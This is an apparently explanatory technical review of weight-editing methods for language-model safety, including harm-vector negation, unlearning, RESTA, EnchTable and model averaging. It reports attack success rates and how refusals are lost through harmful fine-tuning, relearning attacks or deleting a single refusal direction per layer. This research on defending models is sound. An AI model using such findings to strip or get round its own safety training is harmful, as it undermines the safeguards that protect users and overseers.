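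Cao and colleagues say the transfer requires both models to have the same number of layers and attention heads, the same dimensions and the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). These conditions are probably not enough, because two networks that meet them can still have their hidden units in different orders if they started from different random weights. The transfer to Llama 3.1 more likely worked because the two base models are related, as the similarity between their post-training deltas also suggests. The twelve benchmarks don't include any test of refusals. A model can keep its mathematical ability and lose some of its safety, as fine-tuning on harmless data has shown, so a provider who moves a delta to a new base would have to test its safety again from the beginning.

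## Subtracting a delta to remove a behaviour

To remove a behaviour by subtraction, a developer first trains a copy of the model to show more of it. Researchers call the whole five-step procedure negation.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of the unwanted behaviour.
2. Compute the behaviour's task vector, $\tau$, from the copy and the original.
3. Compute $\theta - \lambda\tau$ for a range of coefficients, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
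4. Test each of these models on held-out examples of the behaviour, and on a control task that the edit should leave alone.
5. Keep the largest $\lambda$ at which the loss on the control task stays within a chosen limit.

Only step 1 involves training, so trying many coefficients takes little compute. Ilharco and colleagues introduced negation in 2022. *Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) lists later uses of negation against untruthful answers, social bias and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact).

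### Toxic text in GPT-2

For their main language experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 out of 1. As a control task, they had the model predict Wikipedia text and measured its perplexity. A perplexity of 16.4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 16 equally likely tokens. The researchers kept the largest coefficient that raised perplexity by no more than 0.5. They then generated 1,000 texts from each model, using an opening phrase meant to invite controversy, and had a classifier count the toxic ones.

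| Model | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Random vector applied | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0 | over 10 billion |

Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, the obvious alternative, did worse on both measures, but the difference in toxicity was only ten texts in a thousand, so some of it could be chance. Negation worked less well on smaller models. It lowered the share of toxic texts from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium, and only from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. On harder prompts, chosen to draw out toxic text, even the large model still had a lot of room for improvement.

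### What the two controls rule out

Any large enough change to the weights will damage a model, and a damaged model might produce less toxic text because it produces less of everything. To test this explanation, the experiment used a random vector with the same size as the task vector in every layer but an arbitrary direction. It did not change toxicity.

Gradient ascent is fine-tuning in reverse, so each step makes the toxic comments less probable. It eliminated toxic text, but perplexity rose so high that the model could no longer produce readable language. A low score on the target behaviour is therefore not enough to show that an edit worked. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* attributes the damage to the training objective, which lets the error on the unwanted examples grow without limit and does not separate the targeted ability from the model's other abilities. Training a copy on the unwanted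 examples in the ordinary direction and then subtracting the delta avoids this, because ordinary training has a natural end point.

The image experiments give a more precise comparison with a random vector. Ilharco and colleagues removed the eight CLIP tasks one at a time, under the same 95% limit on ImageNet accuracy that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues later used. The figures are average accuracies in percent for the largest CLIP model that Ilharco and colleagues tested.

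| Model | Target tasks | ImageNet (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector applied | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

For the same loss on ImageNet, the task vector lowered target accuracy by 45.8 points and the random vector by 3.9.

*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) ran a similar check on models that control robots. Subtracting one task's vector reduced success at that task to 0% and left success at the control task at 100%. Adding the vector instead left success at the target task at 50%, and a random change of equal size reduced it by only about 25%. The effect therefore depends on both the vector's direction and its sign.

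Ilharco and colleagues found that negation removed less of a task when fine-tuning had improved the model less at it. They suspect that a small improvement gives a poorly defined direction. This matters for safety because a model that already shows a behaviour strongly may change little when trained to show more of it, so the worst behaviours could be the hardest to subtract. For such cases they suggest training a copy of the model by gradient ascent and moving the original weights only part of the way towards the copy's. On the image tasks, this gave a better balance between forgetting and control accuracy than negation did.

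### What else the delta contains

The main problem with negation is that a delta contains everything fine-tuning changed. A copy trained on toxic comments learns insults, but it can also learn to write short, informal posts about politics. A copy trained on harmful questions and answers is also trained to follow instructions, lay out numbered steps and recall chemistry. Subtracting the delta moves the model away from all of this. Perplexity on Wikipedia text would reveal little of the damage from subtracting the toxic-comment delta, because encyclopaedia articles seldom look like online comments.

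In the *Harry Potter* experiment on Phi-1.5, subtracting one novel's vector weakened the model's recall of another novel almost as much. The measured damage to other abilities also depends on the control task, so testing on only one can miss most of the loss. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), negation at a coefficient of 0.5 lowered accuracy on the target task by 22.0 points. ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but accuracy on CIFAR-100, another general image dataset, fell by 4.2.

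One remedy is to subtract only the part of the delta that is specific to the bad behaviour. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) isolates this part by comparing the toxic vector with vectors from other tasks and splitting off what they share. Accuracy on the control tasks then fell more slowly as the coefficient grew. Results were best when the comparison used all the available vectors and worst when it used only two. This makes sense, because the method can split off fluency only if another vector also contains it.

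*Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) tries to separate the parts by layer. It measures how closely each layer of a delta resembles the change that turned the base model into an instruction-following one, and weights the layers accordingly. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) changes how the copy is trained so that vectors for different tasks are closer to right angles. On a large CLIP model, adding this to one existing fine-tuning method lowered accuracy on the target tasks after negation by a further 10.2 points.

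### Safety Arithmetic

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, apply negation to harmful answers and use a much simpler filter, the size of each change. Their harm vector is the task vector of an aligned chat model fine-tuned on harmful questions with harmful answers. They keep the 10% of its entries with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero:

$$(\tau'_H)_i = \begin{cases} (\tau_H)_i & \text{if } |(\tau_H)_i| \text{ is among the largest 10\%} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

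They then subtract $\lambda\tau'_H$ from the model they want to repair.

The second half of the method changes the activations and leaves the weights as they are. Hazra and colleagues pair each of about 30 harmful questions with a safe answer and with a harmful one. They run both versions through the model, record the activations at the last token in every layer, and find the main direction in which the safe versions differ from the harmful ones. While the model is running, they add a multiple of this direction to the activations at every layer and every token, then rescale the result to the length of the original activation.

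The table gives attack success rates in percent on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The first two models are ordinary chat models. The other three were fine-tuned further, two on mathematics and one on programming.

| Version | Llama 2 Chat | Mistral Instruct | WizardMath | LlamaMath | EvolCodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.8 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 56.7 | 92.2 |
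| Whole harm vector subtracted | 21.7 | 63.1 | 50.8 | 36.0 | 59.8 |
| Largest 10% subtracted | 12.9 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 20.0 | 62.1 |
| Activations changed only | 14.6 | 44.2 | 79.6 | 49.8 | 88.1 |
| Largest 10% subtracted and activations changed | 6.2 | 24.2 | 37.7 | 15.6 | 51.5 |

Subtracting the whole harm vector made the two chat models slightly less safe, raising the attack success rate in nine of the ten combinations of model and test set. Subtracting only the largest 10% of its entries lowered the rate in all ten. A likely reason is that subtracting the full vector also damages the models' existing refusals, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Hazra and colleagues did not search for the best settings, so subtracting the whole vector with a smaller coefficient might have worked as well as discarding 90% of it.

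Filtering mattered less for the fine-tuned models. On WizardMath and EvolCodeAlpaca, the whole vector did about as well as the filtered one. Changing the activations alone barely affected WizardMath, but it lowered the rate by nearly 14 points after the harm vector had been subtracted. RESTA, a method from earlier in 2024, is also based on subtracting a harm vector from a fine-tuned model.

Hazra and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Llama 2 Chat whose stored knowledge they had edited with a single harmless fact. The edit raised the attack success rate on AdvBench from 19.8% to 25.2%. For this model, they subtracted the harm vector only in the edited layer and the layers next to it. This lowered the rate to 12.3%, or to 6.0% when they also applied the change to the activations.

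The harm vector was trained on questions from NicheHazardQA, which is also one of the five test sets, so Llama 2 Chat's fall from 31.6% to 5.7% on that set is weak evidence that the method works on new questions. The choice of 10% rests partly on a test of 200 dangerous questions. Llama 2 Chat complied with 8.5% of them before the subtraction, 6% after subtracting the largest 10% of the vector's entries, and 9% after subtracting the largest 40%, so the results differ by at most six answers. The fall in MMLU scores from subtracting more of the vector was clearer.

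The full method slightly lowered utility scores, although Hazra and colleagues describe this as no degradation. MMLU fell from 46.9% to 45.6% for Llama 2 Chat and from 62.0% to 60.1% for Mistral. WizardMath lost one point on school mathematics, and EvolCodeAlpaca lost two points on programming.

They also measured over-refusal, which many studies skip. Llama 2 Chat refused 17.8% of harmless requests that sound alarming before the treatment and 8.7% after it. The rate also fell for all three fine-tuned models and rose only slightly for Mistral, from 5.2% to 5.7%. The lower attack success rates therefore don't come from refusing everything.

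Only the subtraction can be merged into the weights, so the relevant Llama 2 Chat result for a merged patch is the fall from 19.8% to 12.9%, not the fall to 6.2%.

### Forgetting one request after another

Developers also use negation for unlearning, which means making a model forget particular data, such as a person's private details or a copyrighted book. Deletion requests arrive one at a time, so *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens as the subtractions accumulate.

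The experiments used Phi-1.5 and TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors. The model had learned the answers almost word for word, and it received five requests to forget four authors each. The table compares plain negation with gradient ascent and with ALKN, the method Wuerkaixi and colleagues propose. Utility is a combined score for material the model should keep. The last column shows how closely the model's answers about the authors in the fifth request match the true ones. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and about 0.35 counts as forgotten.

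| Method | Utility at the start | After 1 request | After 3 | After 5 | Match after request 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, with training on data to keep | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Plain negation | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ALKN | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

Plain negation looks good after one request. It lowered the match from 0.96 to 0.40 even though the model knew the material very well, a larger drop than the image experiments might suggest. But after five requests, the model had lost 43% of its utility.

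Part of the loss is simple accumulation, but Wuerkaixi and colleagues identify a second cause. The authors' entries resemble one another, so forgetting the first few also weakens the model's memory of the rest. Fine-tuning then has a stronger effect on the half-forgotten entries. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $\pi$, the training signal for that token is proportional to

$$-\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi}{\pi}$$

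where $\nabla_\theta\pi$ lists how $\pi$ responds to a small change in each weight. A lower $\pi$ in the denominator can make the signal much larger. The copy therefore moves further from the original during step 1 of negation, and the subtraction removes more than it needs to.

ALKN changes the training of the copy in three ways. It gives less weight to tokens that the model already finds improbable. It trains only some of the weights, favouring those that earlier requests did not change and those that can change with little harm to performance on a set of data to keep. It also uses a lower learning rate on weights that earlier requests changed. The first change contributed most to utility, which after five requests was 0.45 with all three changes, 0.34 without the first, and 0.38 or 0.39 without one of the others.

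ALKN fixes much of the problem but not all of it. It kept 87% of the original utility after five requests, compared with 57% for plain negation. It did less well when Wuerkaixi and colleagues had Llama-2-7B forget three *Harry Potter* books in turn. The model's score on a broad test of material from its probable training data fell from 0.76 to 0.56. Several methods based on gradient ascent did worse, and two of them reduced the score to zero.

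### Erased or only suppressed

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information behind it. The strictest standard for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the data. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning", points out that if the deleted data helped the model acquire a useful skill, true unlearning must remove that skill too. A method designed to keep the skill may be valuable, but it is editing or suppression rather than unlearning.

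Negation does not seem to meet the strict standard. TOFU includes a statistical test of whether an edited model's outputs on the forgotten data can be told apart from a retrained model's. In Wuerkaixi and colleagues' results, the p-values for both plain negation and ALKN were below the usual threshold of 0.05 after each of the five requests, so the difference was detectable.

The image experiments show another sign of suppression. Negation lowered the largest CLIP model's accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 76.4% to 2.7%. Guessing would be expected to give 10%, so the model must still be telling the digits apart, as it did when it reversed its answers on the coloured digits.

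Asking about the forgotten material differently can also bring it back. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, report that existing benchmarks miss facts that reappear when someone paraphrases the question or asks it indirectly. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined negation among other methods and found that unlearning tends either to leave knowledge that returns when the prompt emphasises certain keywords, or to damage the model broadly.

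A harder test is to retrain the model briefly and see whether the knowledge returns. The clearest results come from methods other than negation.

- *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) used gradient ascent on Yi-6B, which lowered the score for the targeted knowledge from 78.9 to 0. Retraining brought it back to 78.2. Paraphrased questions, a jailbreak prompt, worked examples in the prompt and rounding the weights to four bits all failed to restore it, so a test limited to these would have counted the knowledge as gone.
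- *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) removed hazardous biological knowledge from Zephyr-7B with a gentler relative of gradient ascent. One pass over 20 to 60 of the forgotten examples was enough to make the harmful answers return.
- *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Two methods that work by disturbing the model's activations regained 27 and 30 points of accuracy. Resistance to retraining can also be misleading, because a model may fail to recover simply because unlearning has wrecked it.

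Retraining data may not need to include the forgotten material to restore it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) recovered forgotten content by fine-tuning on harmless data that excluded it, and attributes this mainly to similar sentence structure. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), by contrast, fine-tuning on irrelevant samples restored nothing, although a few related samples restored the knowledge fully. The two results are compatible if recovery depends on how closely the new data resembles the forgotten material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that unlearning is vulnerable because it mostly changes the dominant directions in a model's activations, and retraining easily reverses those changes.

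The same is probably true of negation, because retraining on the forgotten data repeats step 1 and so should push the weights back along roughly the direction that the subtraction removed. Ilharco and colleagues found that a task vector settles into its final direction early in fine-tuning, which suggests that a short run would be enough. However, the two training runs start from different weights, so only a direct test could show how quickly the behaviour returns.

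A low attack success rate right after a safety patch may therefore not last. A customer who fine-tunes the patched model again, even on harmless data, could undo the subtraction without noticing.

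## Adding a safety vector to a fine-tuned model

If later fine-tuning can undo a patch, a provider should apply the patch after the customer's training is over. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) proposed RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the customer's fine-tuned model. RESTA needs none of the customer's data, and later studies of safety repair often use it as a baseline.

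### A task shift with some safety missing

RESTA starts from a simple model of the damage. Let $s$ be a safety vector and $\tau_{\text{task}}$ the delta that would teach the customer's task without harming safety. What fine-tuning actually produces is

$$\theta_{\text{customer}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \tau_{\text{task}} - c\,s$$

where $c$ is a positive number that measures how much safety the model has lost. The provider doesn't know $c$. It picks a coefficient $\lambda$ and adds the safety vector back:

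$$\theta_{\text{customer}} + \lambda s = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \tau_{\text{task}} - (c - \lambda)\,s$$

If $\lambda$ equals $c$, the last term disappears and the customer gets a model that has learned the task without the damage. If $\lambda$ is smaller than $c$, some damage remains. If it is larger, the model ends up further along $s$ than the aligned model was.

Any delta can be split as in the first equation, for any value of $c$. The substantive assumption is that the damage lies along a single vector, the same one for every customer, and that the remainder is harmless and good at the task. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples can restore refusals. This gives the assumption some support because it suggests that the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data is simple to reverse, but it doesn't show that the same vector would reverse it in every model.

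### Why the vector comes from an unsafe copy

The obvious way to get $s$ is to subtract the model as it was before safety training from the model after it. But the usual training on human preferences teaches helpfulness and harmlessness together, so this delta would contain both. Bhardwaj and colleagues wanted safety alone. They fine-tuned the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers and subtracted the resulting unsafe copy from the original:

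$$s = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}} = -(\theta_{\text{unsafe}} - \theta_{\text{aligned}}) = -\tau_H$$

Here $\tau_H$ is a harm vector like the one that Hazra and colleagues subtract. It follows that

$$\theta_{\text{customer}} + \lambda s = \theta_{\text{customer}} - \lambda\tau_H$$

so adding a safety vector is the same operation as subtracting a harm vector. The only difference from simple negation is that the vector comes from the aligned model and the backbone is a fine-tuned descendant of it. *LSSF* (2026), which uses the same construction, calls the result of harmful fine-tuning the "inverse safety vector".

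RESTA therefore has the same main weakness as negation, a delta that encodes more than the harmful behaviour. Bhardwaj and colleagues rely on earlier work in which models that had lost their safety training this way remained helpful. That suggests moving towards $\theta_{\text{unsafe}}$ preserves helpfulness, but RESTA moves in the opposite direction, from a different starting point.

### The original results

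Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets covering general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, programming, and school mathematics. They trained on each dataset twice, once with LoRA and once by changing all the weights. They made one safety vector for each fine-tuning method and always added it with a coefficient of 0.5. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to four sets of harmful questions. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the five fine-tuned models.

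| Test set | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA + safety vector | All weights | All weights + safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.2 | 33.6 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5 | 18.2 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5 | 29.7 | 10.3 | 12.0 | 2.6 |
| DangerousQA | 1.5 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

The 100 questions used to make the unsafe copy came from CatQA, so the other three test sets are better evidence. On those, Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the average fell from 18.6% to 5.1% with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% with full fine-tuning. The 5.1% includes an optional step called DARE, which deletes a random part of the customer's delta. Without DARE, the LoRA average is 6.2%.

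The models behind these averages differed widely. With the same coefficient, the patch lowered the CatQA harm score from 46.4% to 20.9% for the LoRA model trained on programming, and from 21.2% to 6.2% for the one trained on Hindi instructions. It worked less well on a Chinese version of CatQA, where it lowered the average for two LoRA models from 55.1% to 37.8%, still well above the original Llama model's 15.3%.

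The cost in task performance was small. Each row below gives the score on one test in the model's own field.

| Field | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA + safety vector | All weights | All weights + safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 61.4 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Hindi | 35.6 | 41.5 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| English | 87.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Programming | 11.6 | 15.9 | 14.6 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
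| Mathematics | 22.7 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 31.4 | 31.8 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average drop in score of 2.41% for LoRA and 0.47% for full fine-tuning. Those percentages are relative to the whole score, most of which the model had before fine-tuning. The LoRA models lost, on average, about a fifth of what fine-tuning had added. Some of that could be noise, since the drop in programming amounts to two problems out of 164. None of the five tests would reveal over-refusal.

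They also varied the coefficient for the model trained on Chinese instructions. Its task performance stayed close to its starting level up to a coefficient of 1, while its safety rose to that of the original Llama model. From this result, a provider might reasonably have thought the exact coefficient hardly mattered.

### The 2026 retest

In the paper that introduced TRACE, Li and colleagues tested RESTA for the case where customers fine-tune a model on harmful data. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B for five passes over each dataset. They made the safety vector from 5,000 harmful examples and added it with a coefficient of 1. The table shows safety rates in percent on StrongReject, a separate set of harmful requests. The last three rows show results for fine-tuning on harmless task data mixed with the 500 PureBad examples.

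| Customer's data | Llama, no patch | Llama + RESTA | Qwen, no patch | Qwen + RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Alignment, 100 harmful examples | 18 | 99 | 3 | 10 |
| PureBad, 500 harmful examples | 10 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| SafeRLHF, 1,000 harmful examples | 11 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Dialogue summaries + PureBad | 11 | 13 | 2 | 30 |
| Database queries + PureBad | 20 | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| School mathematics + PureBad | 12 | 21 | 1 | 50 |

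RESTA repaired the first Llama model almost perfectly but had almost no effect on the other two trained only on harmful data. Before the patch, all three had looked about equally unsafe. A model that has barely lost its refusals can get the same safety score as one that training has pushed far past that point, so a provider can't work out $c$ from a safety test. Training on the larger datasets also took more steps, which probably moved the weights further.

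These results don't contradict the original ones, because Bhardwaj and colleagues used harmless data and started from much less damage. Li and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, though they say they chose each baseline's settings for a good balance of safety and utility. For customers with harmless data, the patch at this strength did little harm to performance. Llama's score for summarising dialogues fell from 51 to 49, and its mathematics score rose from 55 to 58.

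A larger coefficient can make a fine-tuned model safer, but it can also ruin the model's performance on its task. Li and colleagues applied the same range of coefficients to two customers' models, one fine-tuned on PureBad and the other on dialogue summaries. From the weakest coefficient to the strongest, the first model's safety rate rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, which still left about a quarter of its answers to harmful requests unsafe. The second model's task accuracy, measured by word overlap with reference summaries, fell from 50.4% to 6.3%, making it useless for summarizing dialogue.

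### Why one coefficient cannot suit every customer

Suppose fine-tuning has removed $c = 0.1$ safety vectors from a harmless customer's model and $c = 2$ from a malicious customer's. A coefficient of 0.1 repairs the first model but leaves 95% of the damage in the second. A coefficient of 2 repairs the second but pushes the first 1.9 safety vectors past the aligned model. A compromise of 1 leaves half the damage in the second and still overshoots by 0.9 in the first.

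Overshooting may do more than make the model too cautious, because $s$ contains more than safety. Subtracting 1.9 harm vectors also subtracts 1.9 times whatever else the harmful examples taught, such as answering the question at all. The steps are also large enough that the combined effect of the deltas may no longer equal the sum of their separate effects.

The direction of $s$ may also be wrong. If one customer's data damages refusals in a way that $s$ doesn't correct, no coefficient will repair that model. The 74.4% ceiling fits this explanation, since even a patch strong enough to ruin a harmless model did not make the harmful one safe. The experiment can't confirm the explanation, however. Li and colleagues respond by training a better patch instead of searching for a better coefficient.

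A provider could instead choose $\lambda$ separately for each customer. Applying a RESTA patch took under seven seconds in the retest, so most of the work would be testing each candidate value on harmful requests and on the customer's own task.

### EnchTable: setting the strength from the customer's delta

*EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates the strength for each model instead of searching for it. To make the safety vector interfere less with other tasks, it still trains the unsafe copy on harmful answers, but through the linear approximation that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used in tangent-space fine-tuning.

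The overall strength depends on the lengths of the two deltas, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

$$\lambda = \beta\,\frac{\lVert\tau\rVert}{\lVert s\rVert}$$

Here $\tau$ is the customer's model weights minus the weights of the pre-trained model it was fine-tuned from, and $\beta$ is normally 0.1. The scaled patch is therefore normally a tenth as long as $\tau$, whatever the length of the raw safety vector.

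A second adjustment weakens the patch in layers where it is likely to disturb the customer's task. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a size. For layer $i$, Wu and colleagues take the larger parts of both deltas and put their output directions side by side in a matrix $U$, their input directions in $V$ and their sizes on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. They then compute an interference score:

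$$r_i = \big\lVert (U^\top U - I)\,\Sigma\,(V^\top V - I) \big\rVert_1$$

If all the directions are perpendicular, $U^\top U$ and $V^\top V$ both equal the identity matrix $I$ and the score is zero. The more they overlap, the higher it gets. The layer's final weights are

$$\theta_i + \lambda\,e^{-r_i}\,s_i$$

so a layer with no overlap gets the patch at full strength, and one with a score of 1 gets 37% of it.

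Wu and colleagues tested this on three public models built on Llama-3-8B. The results are average percentages for the version they used in most of their other tests, which patches only the attention matrices.

| Model | Attack success: no patch | RESTA | EnchTable | Utility: no patch | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 80.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 67.4 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Mathematics | 47.1 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 59.7 | 44.3 | 57.8 |
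| Medicine | 8.3 | 23.3 | 0.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 70.1 |

RESTA did well on the programming model but made the medical model, which had been fairly safe, both less safe and less accurate. It seems to have added too much of the safety vector, and the result shows that an excess can make a model less safe, not just more likely to refuse. Hazra and colleagues similarly found that subtracting a whole harm vector made two chat models slightly less safe. On other models, RESTA had little or no effect. On a programming model built on Mistral, it lowered the attack success rate only from 64.8% to 64.5% and left utility unchanged, while EnchTable lowered the rate to 15.0%. On a Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA, RESTA had no effect, while EnchTable lowered the rate from 27.3% to 5.1%.

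Much of EnchTable's advantage seems to come from how it scales the safety vector. When Wu and colleagues added the linearised vector to the programming model without scaling, the attack success rate was 80.6%, no better than without a patch, and utility did not change. The unscaled vector was probably too short to have an effect, in which case the scaling lengthened it. Scaling alone was not enough. When they scaled a vector from ordinary fine-tuning instead, the attack success rate fell only to 63.7% and utility dropped by almost ten points.

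Someone still has to choose $\beta$. On the programming model, the attack success rate fell as $\beta$ increased to about 0.12, then rose. It was lower than that of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct (3.0%) only when $\beta$ was between about 0.10 and 0.14.

The vector also has to be made from an aligned model. When Wu and colleagues made it from the pre-trained Llama model instead, the patched programming model complied with 72.7% of harmful requests, compared with 2.9% when they used the aligned Llama model. The repair was less effective on requests whose purpose was misrepresented, and the patched programming and mathematics models still complied with 25% to 45% of those.

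The length of the customer's delta is only a rough guide to $c$. A long training run on harmless mathematics can move the weights far without removing many refusals, while training on a few harmful examples can remove most refusals and change the weights only slightly. In the 2026 retest, EnchTable did little better than RESTA. Its safety rates on Llama after training on the three harmful datasets were 100%, 16% and 10%, and it was within six points of RESTA in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and data. Jialin Wu and Zhicong Huang worked on both EnchTable and the retest, so careless use of the method probably doesn't explain the poor results. EnchTable's calculations took about seven minutes per customer.

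### Averaging the models before and after fine-tuning

A provider can also do without a safety vector. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, take a weighted average of the aligned model and the customer's model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{customer}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda\tau$$

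In this formula $\tau$ is the customer's model minus the aligned one, so averaging just shrinks the customer's delta. It requires no harmful data and no unsafe copy. In RESTA's terms, the result is

$$\theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{task}} - \lambda c\,s$$

and the damage shrinks by exactly the same factor as the task shift. If behaviour changed in proportion to the weights, halving the damage would also halve what the customer had gained. Averaging is useful only if the new skill survives the shrinking better than the damage does.

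It usually did in experiments by Farn and colleagues, who fine-tuned three aligned models on four harmless tasks with LoRA, using three random seeds each. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that scored best on the customer's validation data, without looking at safety. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Attack success rates are the percentage of successful attacks on 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote. The scores for medicine and tool use measure similarity to reference answers, out of 100.

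| Task | Score: before | fine-tuned | averaged | Attack success: before | fine-tuned | averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Medicine | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Programming | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Tool use | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The averaged model beat the fully fine-tuned one on all four tasks, perhaps because stopping partway between the two original models undoes some overfitting. Averaging cut the medical model's attack success rate on AdvBench from 30.1% to 0.3%. Fine-tuning had weakened Llama's ability to follow detailed instructions, and averaging recovered most of what was lost. Averaging keeps the weights on the straight line between two related models, so it is less likely to break anything than moving them in a new direction.

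The other models gained less. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on reasoning, averaging lowered its attack success rate from 17.9% to 12.3%, compared with 9.1% before fine-tuning. After training on tool use, the rate rose slightly, from 8.1% to 9.4%. Gemma-2-2B lost little safety in most runs, so there was less to restore.

Averaging avoids the problem of a shared coefficient because each customer gets their own, chosen using validation data that already exists. But Farn and colleagues tested it only with harmless training data and direct requests. If a customer trains on harmful answers, complying with harmful requests is the task, and the coefficient that does best on that customer's validation data will tend to preserve that compliance.

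## Whether safety has its own directions in the weights

A clean safety patch must change the weights in a way that alters how a model handles harmful requests and leaves almost everything else as it was. RESTA assumes that such a change exists, and so does EnchTable, which weakens the patch only in layers where it overlaps with the customer's task. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment, deleting a single direction from each layer made a model comply with three times as many harmful requests and barely lowered its exam scores. Other experiments found that the directions in which alignment training had moved the weights were just as useful for learning mathematics.

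### How much of a delta lies in a set of directions

Changing a layer's matrix changes the layer's output in certain directions. Singular value decomposition, which EnchTable uses to compare deltas, ranks those output directions by the size of the part of the delta that belongs to each. Put the top $k$ directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $U_k$. Everything that one can build by combining these columns forms a subspace, and

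$$P_k = U_kU_k^\top$$

projects onto it. For any other delta $\Delta$ of the same matrix, $P_k\Delta$ is the part inside the subspace and $\Delta - P_k\Delta$ is the part outside. Researchers call the share inside the energy fraction, or simply the overlap:

$$\mathcal{E}_k(\Delta) = \frac{\lVert P_k\Delta\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. On average, $k$ random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions contain $k/d$ of any delta's squared norm, so eight random directions in 4,096 dimensions would contain about 0.2%.

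If safety has its own subspace, deltas that damage safety should lie largely inside it, while a delta that teaches mathematics should overlap with it about as much as a random delta would.

### Deleting one direction from each layer

Wei and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence for separability in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They showed that the weights responsible for safety are sparse and largely separate from those that ordinary performance depends on, according to *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026). But *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) points out that freezing those weights during fine-tuning was not enough to keep the model safe, so fine-tuning can evidently break safety by changing other weights.

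*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported a similar finding in activations. Suppressing one direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Ma and colleagues tested this directly on weights. They took a public copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited to stop refusing, subtracted its weights from the original's, and found the top output directions of the difference in each layer. They then deleted only the first of these directions from each layer of the original model. They counted an attack as successful if two judge models both labelled the answer unsafe. Results are in percent.

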